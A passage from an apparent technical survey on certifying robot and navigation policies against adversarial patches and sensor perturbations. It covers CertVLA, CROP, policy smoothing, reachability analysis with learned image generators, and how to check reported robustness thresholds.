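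With 64 masks, a full check takes 64 runs with one mask and 64 × 64 with two, or 4,160 in total. At five predictions a second, that is almost 14 minutes per decision. Two masks give the same image in either order if they fill the hidden areas the same way, so storing the results would halve the work. CertVLA also drops a first mask as soon as one of its checks fails and stops once a first mask passes them all, so it needs only about 65 runs if the first mask it tries succeeds.

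### The action tolerance and the certificate for a run

For robot arms, whose actions are lists of numbers, CertVLA replaces exact agreement with a tolerance. It measures the difference between two actions in each coordinate as a fraction of the largest possible difference, then averages these fractions over all coordinates and all actions the robot carries out before its next decision.

Some masks affect the action more than others even without an attack. Lu and colleagues therefore record how much each pair of masks changes the action in clean runs, and use the 95th percentile of those changes as the unit of measurement for that pair. A pair that hides the object to be picked up might have a larger unit than one that hides only empty table.

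They then use a second group of clean runs to set a single limit in these units. For each run, they find the smallest limit at which every decision would have had at least one passing first mask. A calibration level α sets the final limit so that at least a share 1 − α of new clean runs should pass, provided the new runs resemble the calibration runs. Lu and colleagues chose α = 0.5, which allows up to half of clean runs to go uncertified. With 99 calibration runs, for example, the limit would be the 50th smallest value. A lower α would certify more runs but loosen the tolerance.

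If no first mask passes at some decision, the robot carries out the action that came closest to passing in the checks made. It can still finish the task, but the run loses its certificate. In a certified run, every decision passed, so each executed action was within tolerance of one that the policy would have chosen at the same point with the patch hidden, even if the patch moved between decisions.

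This does not guarantee that the robot completes its task, which Lu and colleagues prove only under the extra assumption that every run within the tolerance succeeds. It also does not guarantee the action the policy would have chosen from the full clean image, because the comparison image has two areas hidden.

The tolerance is also hard to interpret because it comes from the policy's own variation, not from a physical limit. A policy that reacts strongly to masks gets larger units, which loosen the check, so a higher certified rate does not necessarily mean a more robust policy. Averaging can also hide a large error in one coordinate. In a seven-coordinate action, an average difference of 2% could be a 14% error in a single coordinate.

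### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Lu and colleagues tested four models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which robot arms move household objects. The attacks used either a printed patch or a pattern on an object's surface. The table shows average success rates across four groups of tasks, with the defence running. OpenVLA had extra training on masked images.

| Model | Patch: succeeded | Patch: succeeded with certificate | Surface pattern: succeeded | Surface pattern: succeeded with certificate |
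|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The averages hide some weak spots. On the longest tasks, surface patterns left OpenVLA with a success rate of 37% and OpenVLA-OFT with 40%.

The certified rates are also higher than expected from the calibration. A limit near the median should let about half of clean runs pass, yet 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs under patch attack succeeded with a certificate. The calibration runs probably differed from the test runs, perhaps because the robot behaves differently when it follows masked images. Such a difference would not affect the certificate against patches, but it would undermine the promised pass rate for clean runs.

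Larger masks lowered both success and certified rates because they hide more of the scene. Certifying against larger patches with masks of the same size also lowered both rates, because it requires more masks. With the patch size fixed, using more but smaller masks improved the certified rates but required more runs of the policy.

On a real arm, π0.5 picked up and placed objects in ten trials per condition:

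| Condition | Rate |
|---|---|
| No patch | 90% |
| Patch, no defence | 40% |
| Patch, with defence | 60% |
| Patch, with defence, succeeded with certificate | 30% |

With the defence, the real arm succeeded in two more trials out of ten. If the defence had no effect, a gain at least that large would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The simulation results are therefore much better evidence that CertVLA works.

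### What a moving camera would change

Lu and colleagues tested manipulation, not navigation. Their real robot arm had one camera on its wrist and another that viewed the scene from outside. A navigation agent's cameras all move with it, so a sticker fills more of the image as the agent approaches, and below some distance it exceeds a patch limit set in pixels.

The patch limits that Lu and colleagues tried included 38 pixels. In an image 224 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, a 20 cm sticker straight ahead is that wide from about 0.6 m away, and a poster 1 m wide is from 2.9 m. A second sticker in view would violate the single-patch assumption unless one mask could hide both.

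Distant landmarks cause the opposite problem. In the same image, a door 80 cm wide is 9 pixels across from 10 m away, so a mask 75 pixels wide, another setting from the tests, could hide it completely. If the instruction is to go through that door, the policy may well choose a different action when the mask covers it, and the decision would then not be certified even if the image contained no patch.

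Masking takes more runs when the agent has several cameras. With four views and 64 masks per view, certifying against a patch that appears in only one view at a time takes 256 masks and up to 65,792 runs per decision. A patch on the border between two views would need masks that cover part of both.

Policies that use stored frames are even harder to certify. A sticker that the robot has been approaching appears at a different place and size in each frame, and the masks must cover it in all of them for the guarantee to hold. If the sticker could be anywhere in each of nine frames, 64 masks per frame would give 64⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, combinations for the first mask alone. A practical method would have to use the robot's known movement to predict where the sticker appears in each frame, or limit how many earlier frames the policy receives.

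## From a single decision to a whole route

A certified radius covers one decision, but a robot may make hundreds on the way to its goal. The simplest way to extend the guarantee to a whole route is to take the smallest radius along it. Wu and colleagues use this rule in CROP, with the per-action radii from the previous section. If a route has three decisions with radii of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.25, a perturbation smaller than 0.12 at every step cannot change any of them.

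The proof goes step by step. The first decision stays the same, so the robot ends up where it would have without the perturbation. Its cameras then show the same scene, apart from the next perturbation, so the second radius applies, and so on for each later step. The proof works only in a deterministic world, where the same action in the same place always has the same result. If a wheel slips or a person walks past, the robot receives an observation for which nobody has computed a radius.

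### Long routes and hesitant steps

The smallest radius tends to shrink as the route gets longer. If 1% of a policy's observations have a radius below 0.05 and these occur at random, a 10-step route has about a 10% chance of including one, and a 500-step route has a 99% chance.

The choice at the step that sets the limit may not affect whether the robot reaches its goal. For example, the robot may be undecided between turning before it moves forward and turning afterwards, when either would get it there. If the two options tie exactly, the radius is zero and the rule guarantees nothing about the route.

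Wu and colleagues also report the share of steps whose radius is at least a given size. In the example, two of the three steps have a radius of at least 0.2. This share helps a tester find weak spots but does not guarantee the route, because a single changed decision can take the robot to places the tester never examined.

Sampling error is a smaller problem. CROP needs two statistical bounds per decision, or 1,000 for a 500-step route. For all of them to hold with 95% confidence, each can have at most a 0.005% chance of being wrong. With 10,000 noisy copies per decision, this raises the correction for sampling error from 0.012 to 0.022. The radius in the earlier CROP example falls only from 0.32 to 0.31.

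### Policies with memory

The step-by-step proof fails for an agent with memory, even in a deterministic world, because the input at the second step still contains the perturbation from the first. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) models this for agents that choose actions from several recent frames. The attacker can change each frame only once, when it arrives, and the changed frame then stays in memory.

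The smallest-radius rule still works if each radius covers all the frames together, but this leaves less room for change in each frame. With four frames, a radius of 0.12 allows a Euclidean change of only 0.06 in each.

Kumar and colleagues compared two agents that balance a pole on a cart, one using five frames and the other only the latest. A single frame contains everything needed for this task. Without any defence, the five-frame agent was much more vulnerable to attack, probably because it had 20 inputs instead of four.

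Some policies store a running summary instead of old frames. Suppose a policy keeps 90% of its old memory value at each step, adds the new reading, and turns when the total reaches a certain level. If the memory is 0.4 below that level, the latest reading alone would have to be wrong by 0.4 to cause a turn. But an error of 0.05 at every step builds up as

0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …),

which exceeds 0.4 after 16 steps. The full series adds up to 10, so only a lasting error of 0.04 or less never causes a turn. A tester who perturbed only the latest reading would put the limit at 0.4, which is ten times too high. For such a policy, the tester has to perturb all the readings since the start of the run, or at least all those that still have a noticeable effect.

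### Searching all the routes a perturbation could cause

CertVLA's full-run certificate, described earlier, allows a robot's actions to vary within a tolerance. A *reward certificate* allows the actions to change in any way, as long as the total reward for the episode stays above a proven minimum. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the average reward is the success rate.

One of CROP's methods finds this minimum by building a tree of possible routes. At each step, it computes the perturbation size at which the second-best action becomes possible, then the third-best, and so on. It starts with no perturbation and raises the size to the next value that makes a new action possible somewhere. It then simulates the new routes to their ends and records the lowest reward.

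Suppose the route with radii of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.25 earns a reward of 10. A changed decision at the second step leads to a detour that earns 8. On the detour, a decision with a radius of 0.20 could send the robot into a dead end, which earns nothing.

| Perturbation at each step | Possible outcomes | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.12 | Original route | 10 |
| 0.12 to just under 0.20 | Original route or detour | 8 |
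| 0.20 or more | Dead end also possible | 0 |

The smallest-radius rule would give no guarantee from 0.12 upwards, although the robot still reaches its goal up to 0.20.

The number of routes can grow quickly, reaching about a million with two possible actions at each of 20 steps. Wu and colleagues skip branches that cannot affect the result and reuse stored results, but their method still needs a deterministic simulator that can restart from any point on a route.

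In the road-crossing game Freeway, the guaranteed reward matched the reward under attack over a wide range of perturbation sizes, so the bound could not have been higher in that range. In Pong, the method gave a non-zero guarantee only with little smoothing noise and small perturbations. Some policies earned the same reward under attack but had very different guarantees, so testing them only with an attack would not have revealed the difference.

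### Bounds from complete noisy runs

CROP can also add noise at every step of complete runs and use the rewards to bound how much an attack could lower the total reward. This works in environments with some randomness and doesn't need a search tree.

The first version bounds the average reward. If each step's perturbation has a length of up to ε and the run has H steps, all the perturbations together have a length of up to ε√H. The average can then fall by at most

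(highest reward − lowest reward) × √(2/π) × ε√H/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5, 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, this is 1.6. Even a policy that always succeeds would have a guaranteed average of −0.6, which is useless because no run can earn less than 0.

The second version bounds a percentile instead. The median reward under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the rewards in noisy runs without an attack. For any percentile p, the lower one is

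p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ).

Here Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, so it converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For the median, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. With the same ε and σ, ε√H/σ is 2 after 100 steps, and Φ(−2) is about 2.3%. After 400 steps it is 4, and Φ(−4) is about 0.003%.

| Steps | Percentile that bounds the median | Noisy runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.9% | 18 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 130 |
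| 225 | 0.13% | 2,200 |
| 400 | 0.003% | 95,000 |

The last column follows from the 3/n rule for random sampling. It gives roughly how many runs a tester needs to be 95% confident that at least one reward is at or below the required percentile. If so, the lowest observed reward is a valid lower bound on that percentile.

Suppose the robot reaches its goal in 98% of noisy runs of a 100-step route. The 2.3rd percentile is then a success, so at least half of the runs under attack also succeed. If the robot reaches its goal in only 97% of noisy runs, the 2.3rd percentile is a failure, and the median bound gives no guarantee.

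### Policy smoothing against an attacker who adapts

An attacker can watch the robot and adapt. The robot's first move reveals something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. The noisy observations over the run then no longer follow a bell curve that has only been shifted, so the standard smoothing proof doesn't apply. In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues criticise CROP for covering only attackers who do not adapt. This criticism applies more to CROP's bounds from noisy runs than to its tree search, which follows every action that a perturbation within the limit could cause, however the attacker chooses it.

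Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not help the attacker in the worst case. Their attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, which limits the Euclidean length of all the perturbations together. The most harmful strategy in the worst possible environment is to spend all of B on one input number at the first step. If the policy succeeds in a share p of noisy runs, it therefore succeeds under any such attack with a probability of at least

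Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

A perturbation of 0.1 at each of 100 steps uses a budget of 0.1 × √100 = 1. With σ = 0.5, a success rate of 98% in noisy runs guarantees at least 52% under attack, and 97% guarantees at least 45%. These guarantees match the percentile bound, so the proof by Kumar and colleagues also supports that bound against adaptive attackers.

Their method, *policy smoothing*, runs the policy on one noisy copy of each observation. It doesn't need a vote over thousands of copies, so even a large navigator could use it at its normal speed. The policy must still work on noisy input, and the tester needs many complete runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes, which would take a real robot more than 11 days of nonstop driving if each route lasted 100 seconds.

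For camera images, the budget is even smaller than the radii for single decisions. If a budget of 1 is spread evenly over 500 steps, each value in a 224 by 224 colour image can change by about 0.03 of a grey level.

### Why a long game defeated the certificate

Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on a version of Pong that ends at the first goal, typically after about 100 steps. The smoothed agent's certified average reward was higher than what an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agent did much better under attack than its certificate guaranteed, but the researchers could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

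The agent's actions were partly random in this test because Pong is otherwise deterministic, so an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen. A robot tested on one route in a deterministic simulator could likewise memorise the route and pass with its cameras covered.

The certificate failed for the full game of Pong, which is played to 21 goals. Its formula allows for an environment where one early perturbation ruins everything that follows, but each round of Pong is nearly independent of the last. Disturbing 21 rounds equally takes √21, or about 4.6, times the perturbation budget for one round, while the agent's tolerance for noise stays the same.

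Similarly, on a route through many rooms, a wrong turn in the first room may delay the robot by only a few seconds, yet the formula treats it as if it could decide the whole route. A tester could certify each room separately, but would need noisy runs from every position where the robot might enter.

### Later reward certificates

Kumar and colleagues divide the range of rewards into levels and bound the chance of exceeding each one. Mu and colleagues bound the average reward more directly. They limit how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy runs, then find the lowest average reward within that limit. This is a convex optimisation problem with two unknowns, which standard software solves quickly. They used 1,000 episodes to find the solution and another 10,000 to turn it into a bound with 99% confidence.

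Their bounds were tighter than those of Kumar and colleagues, especially in Freeway, though the advantage shrank as noise increased. Each calculation for the cart and pole took 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.039. They also beat CROP, but the comparison used CROP's weak bound on the average rather than its tree search.

The improvement probably comes from making better use of a limited number of runs. With unlimited runs and finely spaced reward levels, no valid method using the same information could improve on the bound of Kumar and colleagues, because one can construct an environment that attains it exactly.

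Mu and colleagues also give a certificate for a limit on the sum of the sizes of all the changes. A Euclidean certificate already covers this case, although they say earlier methods cannot, because the Euclidean length of a list of changes is never greater than the sum of their sizes. Another of their certificates covers attacks that replace a limited number of the agent's actions rather than change its observations.

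An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a score that penalises variable rewards:

(1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward)), with β below zero.

For small β, this score is about the average plus β/2 times the variance. Suppose one policy always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest. Both average 0.9, but with β = −0.6 the second policy scores only 0.87.

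The experiments used a simulated moon lander, the cart and pole, and a problem about when to repair a machine. Policies trained with moderate caution generally had higher certified bounds than policies trained only for the average, but too much caution lowered the bounds. In the moon lander, they rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The machine problem suggests that moderate caution helps because a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so it is more likely to make the same choice when the reading is somewhat wrong. An overcautious policy wastes money on repairs.

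The moon lander results at the largest budgets deserve little weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the budgets went up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, a policy that succeeds in 99.99% of noisy runs has a guaranteed success rate of only about 1% at a budget of 0.3, and practically zero at larger budgets.

Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state. They argue that an early perturbation affects everything that follows, but this does not prove that perturbing only the initial state is the worst case. The proof by Kumar and colleagues probably justifies the assumption for the budgets used here, since it shows that spreading a Euclidean budget over later steps gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case.

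### Tracking every position the robot could reach

*Reachability analysis* starts with a range of possible positions and computes a set for each step that contains every position the robot could be in after that step. If none of these sets includes a collision, the robot is safe, even if its decisions change along the way.

Take a robot that approaches a wall and should stop half a metre away. At each step, it moves forward by a tenth of the measured distance beyond 0.5 m. If the true distance is d and the sensor error is e, the next distance is

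d − 0.1 × (d + e − 0.5) = 0.9d + 0.05 − 0.1e.

Suppose the robot starts 2.0 to 2.1 m from the wall and its sensor's error is at most 0.05 m either way. After one step, the distance is between 1.845 and 1.945 m. Further steps move this range towards 0.45 to 0.55 m. The robot never gets closer than 0.45 m, so it cannot hit the wall even if its sensor is wrong at every step.

A binary search over the error gives a threshold for the whole run. With errors of up to e metres, the closest the robot can get to the wall is 0.5 − e metres, so it stays clear for any error below 0.5 m. This threshold ensures safety, but the robot's decisions may still change below it.

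The computed sets are hard to keep tight. If a verifier bounds the distance and the movement separately, it does not account for the fact that a robot farther from the wall also moves farther. The range after one step is then 1.835 to 1.955 m, which is 20% too wide. The excess grows at every step, and after 21 steps the range includes the wall, so the proof fails even though the robot is safe.

### Controllers that receive the exact state

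An annual competition compares tools for this kind of analysis. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's edition, in which teams applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to the same 12 problems as last year. The neural networks receive the system's state, such as position and speed, instead of camera images.

The problem closest to indoor navigation uses a simple model of a car, controlled by a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. The car starts somewhere in a square with sides of 0.05, with its heading uncertain by about half a degree. A tool has to prove that the car reaches a target zone within 10 seconds, or 50 decisions. In another problem, a car controlled by a network with five layers of 20 neurons follows one that suddenly brakes. The tool has to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for five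 seconds.

CORA first simulates random runs to look for failures. If it finds one, it confirms it with reachability analysis; otherwise, it attempts a proof. CROWN-Reach combines the straight-line bounds of α,β-CROWN with a separate method for the car's movement. It splits the starting region when the result is too loose.

The tools do not all solve exactly the same problem. Most of the networks make a new decision at fixed intervals, but immrax treats them as if they reacted continuously. Its proofs may therefore not cover errors that arise while a robot acts on an outdated decision.

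These proofs cover different starting positions but not sensor errors. To include sensor errors, a tester would widen the network's input range at every decision, as in the wall example. That is straightforward when the input is a position or a distance, but a camera image needs another step.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Several research groups train a neural network to generate the camera's image from the robot's position, because no formula does this for a real room. A verifier can then bound the images, the actions and the next positions in turn, as Estornell and colleagues did for their simulated arms.

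Early generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also take random numbers as input to vary the images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which real conditions a given range of them covers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the random inputs in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so their generator produces exactly one image for each position. They trained it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller, and to make the controller choose the same action as with the original image.

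They tested four simulated systems over 20 steps. The verifier had 400 or 800 seconds per system on an ordinary processor to prove, for as much of the starting region as possible, that a requirement is always met or always violated.

| System | Time covered by 20 steps | Starting region settled | Average path error from using generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.4 s | 91.8% | 0.80% |
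| Car climbing a hill | Not given | 99.0% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 1 s | 95.7% | 0.08% |
| Car braking behind another | 2 s | 44.5% | 4.45% |

The last column shows the difference between runs with generated images and runs with the simulator's own images, as a share of each state variable's range. Replacing the new generator with a GAN made the computed range for how well a run met the requirement 1.9 to 69 times as wide.

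Geng and colleagues attribute 67% to 78% of the remaining looseness, depending on the system, to the bounds on the image generator and controller, and the rest to the bounds on movement. They reduced the looseness by splitting the starting region along whichever variable most changed the controller's later actions. The cart's speed, for instance, is invisible in a single image but affects every later image. Splitting this way left 8.2% of the cart-and-pole region unsettled, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable instead.

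### Emergency braking over 238 steps

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, studied a much longer run, in which a simulated car approaches a stationary obstacle and decides how hard to brake 20 times a second, for up to 238 steps (11.9 seconds). The car starts up to 60 m from the obstacle at up to 30 m/s. They divided these starting conditions into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

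Their procedure first simulates thousands of runs from each cell to look for a collision. If it finds none, it computes the reachable sets forwards from the cell, and splits the cell if they are too loose. For the hardest cells, it also works backwards from the collision to show that the car cannot reach the obstacle from any of its possible positions partway through the run. The backward step produced more than half of the proofs.

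| Image generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Unsettled | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 GPU-hours |
| Greyscale GAN, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| New colour generator, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unsettled cells.

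The collisions are weak evidence about the controller, because no controller could avoid the obstacle from nearly a third of the starting region. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 m to stop from 30 m/s.

The colour generator has a single extra input, the height of the sun, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. The proof allows this height to change freely at every step, so it covers more variation in light than any real day could produce. It therefore gives a guarantee against changes in light over a whole run, which a threshold for one decision cannot give. But it covers only light changes that the generator can reproduce, not dirt on the lens or a tilted camera.

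How many cells can be proved safe depends heavily on the network that reads the images. In 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues could prove 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with a larger attention network. But the larger attention network estimated distances more than twice as accurately as the convolutional one.

Even this long run involves only two quantities, distance and speed. A robot in a building also has a sideways position and a heading. Splitting one more quantity into 100 parts would make a million cells, which would take about 100,000 GPU-hours at the greyscale problem's average GPU time per cell.

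### Whether the proof holds for the real camera

Both groups acknowledge that their proofs apply only to the system with generated images. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on images from a driving simulator, and no proof relates its images to those from a real camera. Geng and colleagues likewise measured their generator's accuracy only by experiment.

Both generators make sizeable errors. On a scale from 0 to 255, the colour generator's typical error per value was about 30 levels, and the greyscale GAN's was about 47. The only braking problem with every cell settled relies on the GAN, the less accurate of the two. The GAN's training images are not public, and if they came from different scenes, the comparison may understate its accuracy.

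A verifier could in principle allow for such errors by widening the range of images at every step. But the verification problems for image networks described earlier often allow changes of only 1 to 8 levels, so a margin of 30 would probably make the bounds useless. A 30-level error also matters less on the sky than on the obstacle, which is why Geng and colleagues trained their generator to preserve the controller's actions. Because the generator is trained for one controller, a tester who retrains the controller has to check the generator again and perhaps retrain it.

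Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found with a learned generator also occur on real systems. That supports using generators to search for failures, but it does not mean that proofs of safety also carry over to real systems. The rover experiments described earlier had the same asymmetry between failures and successes in simulation.

A more promising approach is to measure how much the controller's action differs between real and generated images, then add that difference to the range of actions at every step. Geng and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their braking car, but a proof would need a limit on the largest difference. For future work, they suggest bounding the gap between the real and simulated paths statistically. The guarantee for the real robot would then hold with a stated confidence, and only in conditions like those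 where the real images were recorded.

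## Checking a reported threshold before relying on it

A policy that always drives forward has an unlimited robustness threshold because no change in its input alters its decision. It would pass any robustness test, even though it would drive into walls. A reviewer should therefore check whether a policy's decisions are correct before assessing how stable they are.

### Changes that a policy should notice

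*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls an input change "semantic" if it alters the right answer, as decided by a judge such as a person, and "nuisance" if it doesn't. A network can fail by changing its answer after a nuisance change or by keeping the same answer after a semantic one. A robustness threshold detects only the first failure.

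To show how much a classifier can miss, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that also runs backwards, turning its internal values back into an image. Only some of those values affect the class scores. The researchers took those values from one photograph and the rest from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. Using a gradient search, they found similar failures in an ordinary network. They partly blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough clues to pick the right class, not for using all of them.

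*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that failed within its certified radius. On 87% of test images, the classifier had a proof that it would give the right label for any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers redrew digits by hand within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of these images. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the right label stays the same within the limit.

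Training classifiers to resist small perturbations can make them miss semantic changes more often than ordinary classifiers do, as Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

An overly large threshold is less of a concern for today's camera certificates, because their radii are so small. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple took a Euclidean change of 19, whereas LipNeXt's certified radius is 1. The concern matters more for lidar, where a reviewer can calculate the largest acceptable threshold. Suppose a robot has to turn when an obstacle is less than 0.5 m away, and it measures one at 0.9 m. A real change of just over 0.4 m should alter its decision. If a report certifies "forward" for errors of up to 0.45 m, it shows that the robot would keep driving towards an obstacle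 0.45 m away.

### Robot models that ignore their instructions

A model can seem robust to rewording because the words have little effect on it. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the LIBERO robot-arm tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. With blank instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on the group of tasks about picking out objects. When the researchers replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell to nearly zero, and the models still tended to reach for the original object.

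In these results, some models still respond to some instructions. A 25-point drop is not negligible, and the original OpenVLA lost 50 points. Blank instructions also made OpenVLA-OFT much worse at long tasks.

Newer models score higher on the same benchmark. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5 across all seven kinds of change, and *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for ABot-M0 on reworded instructions. *RoboSeed* cautions that such results do not show that a model understands all language variations.

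*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a stricter test that replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A modified version of π0 still succeeded in 62.5% of runs on average. It reached 96.2% on the object tasks but only 5.4% on the Goal group, where the same scene allows several tasks. In the other groups, the images alone were often enough to identify the task.

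Navigation models have the same weakness. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on recorded robot journeys with matching instructions and found that it largely ignored language. It could still follow "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding the chairs was enough. In such recordings, each view usually comes with only one action, so a model can learn to predict the action from the view alone. Training instructions also vary little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% had unique wording.

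Glossop and colleagues therefore added alternative instructions and actions for the same views. This improved success by 27% on 27 real-world tasks, although only about 70% of the sampled alternatives were accurate. Instructions matter to some agents even without these additions. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), agents trained without instructions succeeded less often than those trained with them.

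### Pairing each test with a change that matters

Pairing each harmless change with one that should alter the decision exposes a policy that ignores its input. Peng and colleagues did this in the tests described earlier, pairing reworded instructions with reversed turns. They reversed a turn only where the floor was open on both sides. The table shows how often each agent turned in the original direction.

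| Agent | Original instruction | First turn reversed |
|---|---|---|
| CA-Nav | 64.6% | 67.1% |
| AwareVLN | 91.5% | 54.9% |
| Peng and colleagues' navigator | 82.9% | 22.0% |

CA-Nav, which uses a language model only to split the instruction into steps, seemed fairly stable under rewording. It succeeded on 21% to 28% of the reworded instructions, compared with 26% of the originals. But reversing the turn in the instruction had almost no effect on which way it went. For all three agents, the rest of each instruction still described the original route, so an agent that relied on landmarks had some reason to follow that route.

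A reviewer can build similar pairs for other inputs:

| Should not alter the decision | Should alter the decision |
|---|---|
| A lidar error within its limit | A box that blocks the path |
| Dimmer light | The same dim light, with the door closed |
| A sticker beside the doorway | A chair in the doorway |
| A reworded instruction | The same instruction with left and right swapped |
| Another name for the target | The name of an object that is not there |

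*VLN-NF* (2026) provides instructions for which the agent should report that it cannot find the object, but it may instead choose a similar one or search indefinitely. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026) suggests a simpler control, which is to give the agent a random or incorrect instruction and measure how far its success rate falls.

A policy should pass a pair only if it keeps its decision after the first change and makes the right new decision after the second. The always-forward policy passes everything in the left column but no pairs. The second change should be the smaller one where possible, because otherwise a policy could pass by reacting to any large change.

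### Which observations the figure covers

A report should state how many observations the supplier tested, where they came from and what share the verifier certified. A hundred consecutive frames from one corridor are little better than a single frame. Sampling corridors, doorways and junctions separately and reporting a share for each is more useful. Even with 100 unrelated observations, a certified share of 57% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

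Unsettled cases can also change a comparison. Ladner and colleagues give results for two image classifiers, one wider than the other, with a limit of 2 grey levels per pixel:

| Network | Certified | Ran out of time | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The standard network has the higher certified share, but the wide one could be more robust if most of its unsettled cases are safe. Readers can't see this possibility if a report gives only the certified share.

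### Whether another training run would agree

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights, which depend on a starting number called the seed. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All ten were about 99.5% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on each network using the same 100 images, with a limit of five minutes per query.

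| Largest change per pixel | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The certified shares of the best and worst networks differed by as much as 83 points. Accuracy gave no hint of this.

The thresholds themselves probably varied much less. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001, so a difference of 28.9 points corresponds to a shift in the thresholds of about 0.001, or 14%. Many images have thresholds close to 0.007, so a small shift moves many of them from one side of that value to the other. A report that lists the certified radii, rather than the share above one chosen size, is less sensitive to this effect.

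Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation of the certified share ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the perturbation size. They split the 100 test images in half to see whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. For digits, the correlation was at least 0.97, but for frost it fell as low as 0.31. With only 50 images in each half, chance may explain part of that weak correlation.

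They compare this variation with 11 papers that report certified robustness gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, including LipNeXt's 8%. The comparison is only suggestive, because their own networks were trained in the ordinary way and might vary more than networks trained to be robust.

A proof about one set of weights holds regardless of how networks trained from other random seeds behave. Variation between seeds matters when a supplier retrains the network or claims that its training method is better than another. The reviewer should ask how many networks the supplier trained and whether the report describes the best one or a typical one.

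### Whether the sensor errors match the assumptions

*Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) shows how a guarantee can fail when sensor errors persist. A simulated robot moves across a grid map. Each scan gives every visible cell a noisy reading that averages +1 if the cell is occupied and −1 if it is free. The robot adds up the readings and moves only when it has enough evidence that every cell it is about to enter is free. If the noise is independent from scan to scan and its size is known, the chance of a collision during a run is at most 5%.

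On a map of 512 by 512 cells, the evidence for each cell has to reach

ln(262,144/0.05) ≈ 15.5.

With a noise standard deviation σ of 1.2, each scan of a free cell adds an average of 2/σ² ≈ 1.4, so the robot needs about 11 scans.

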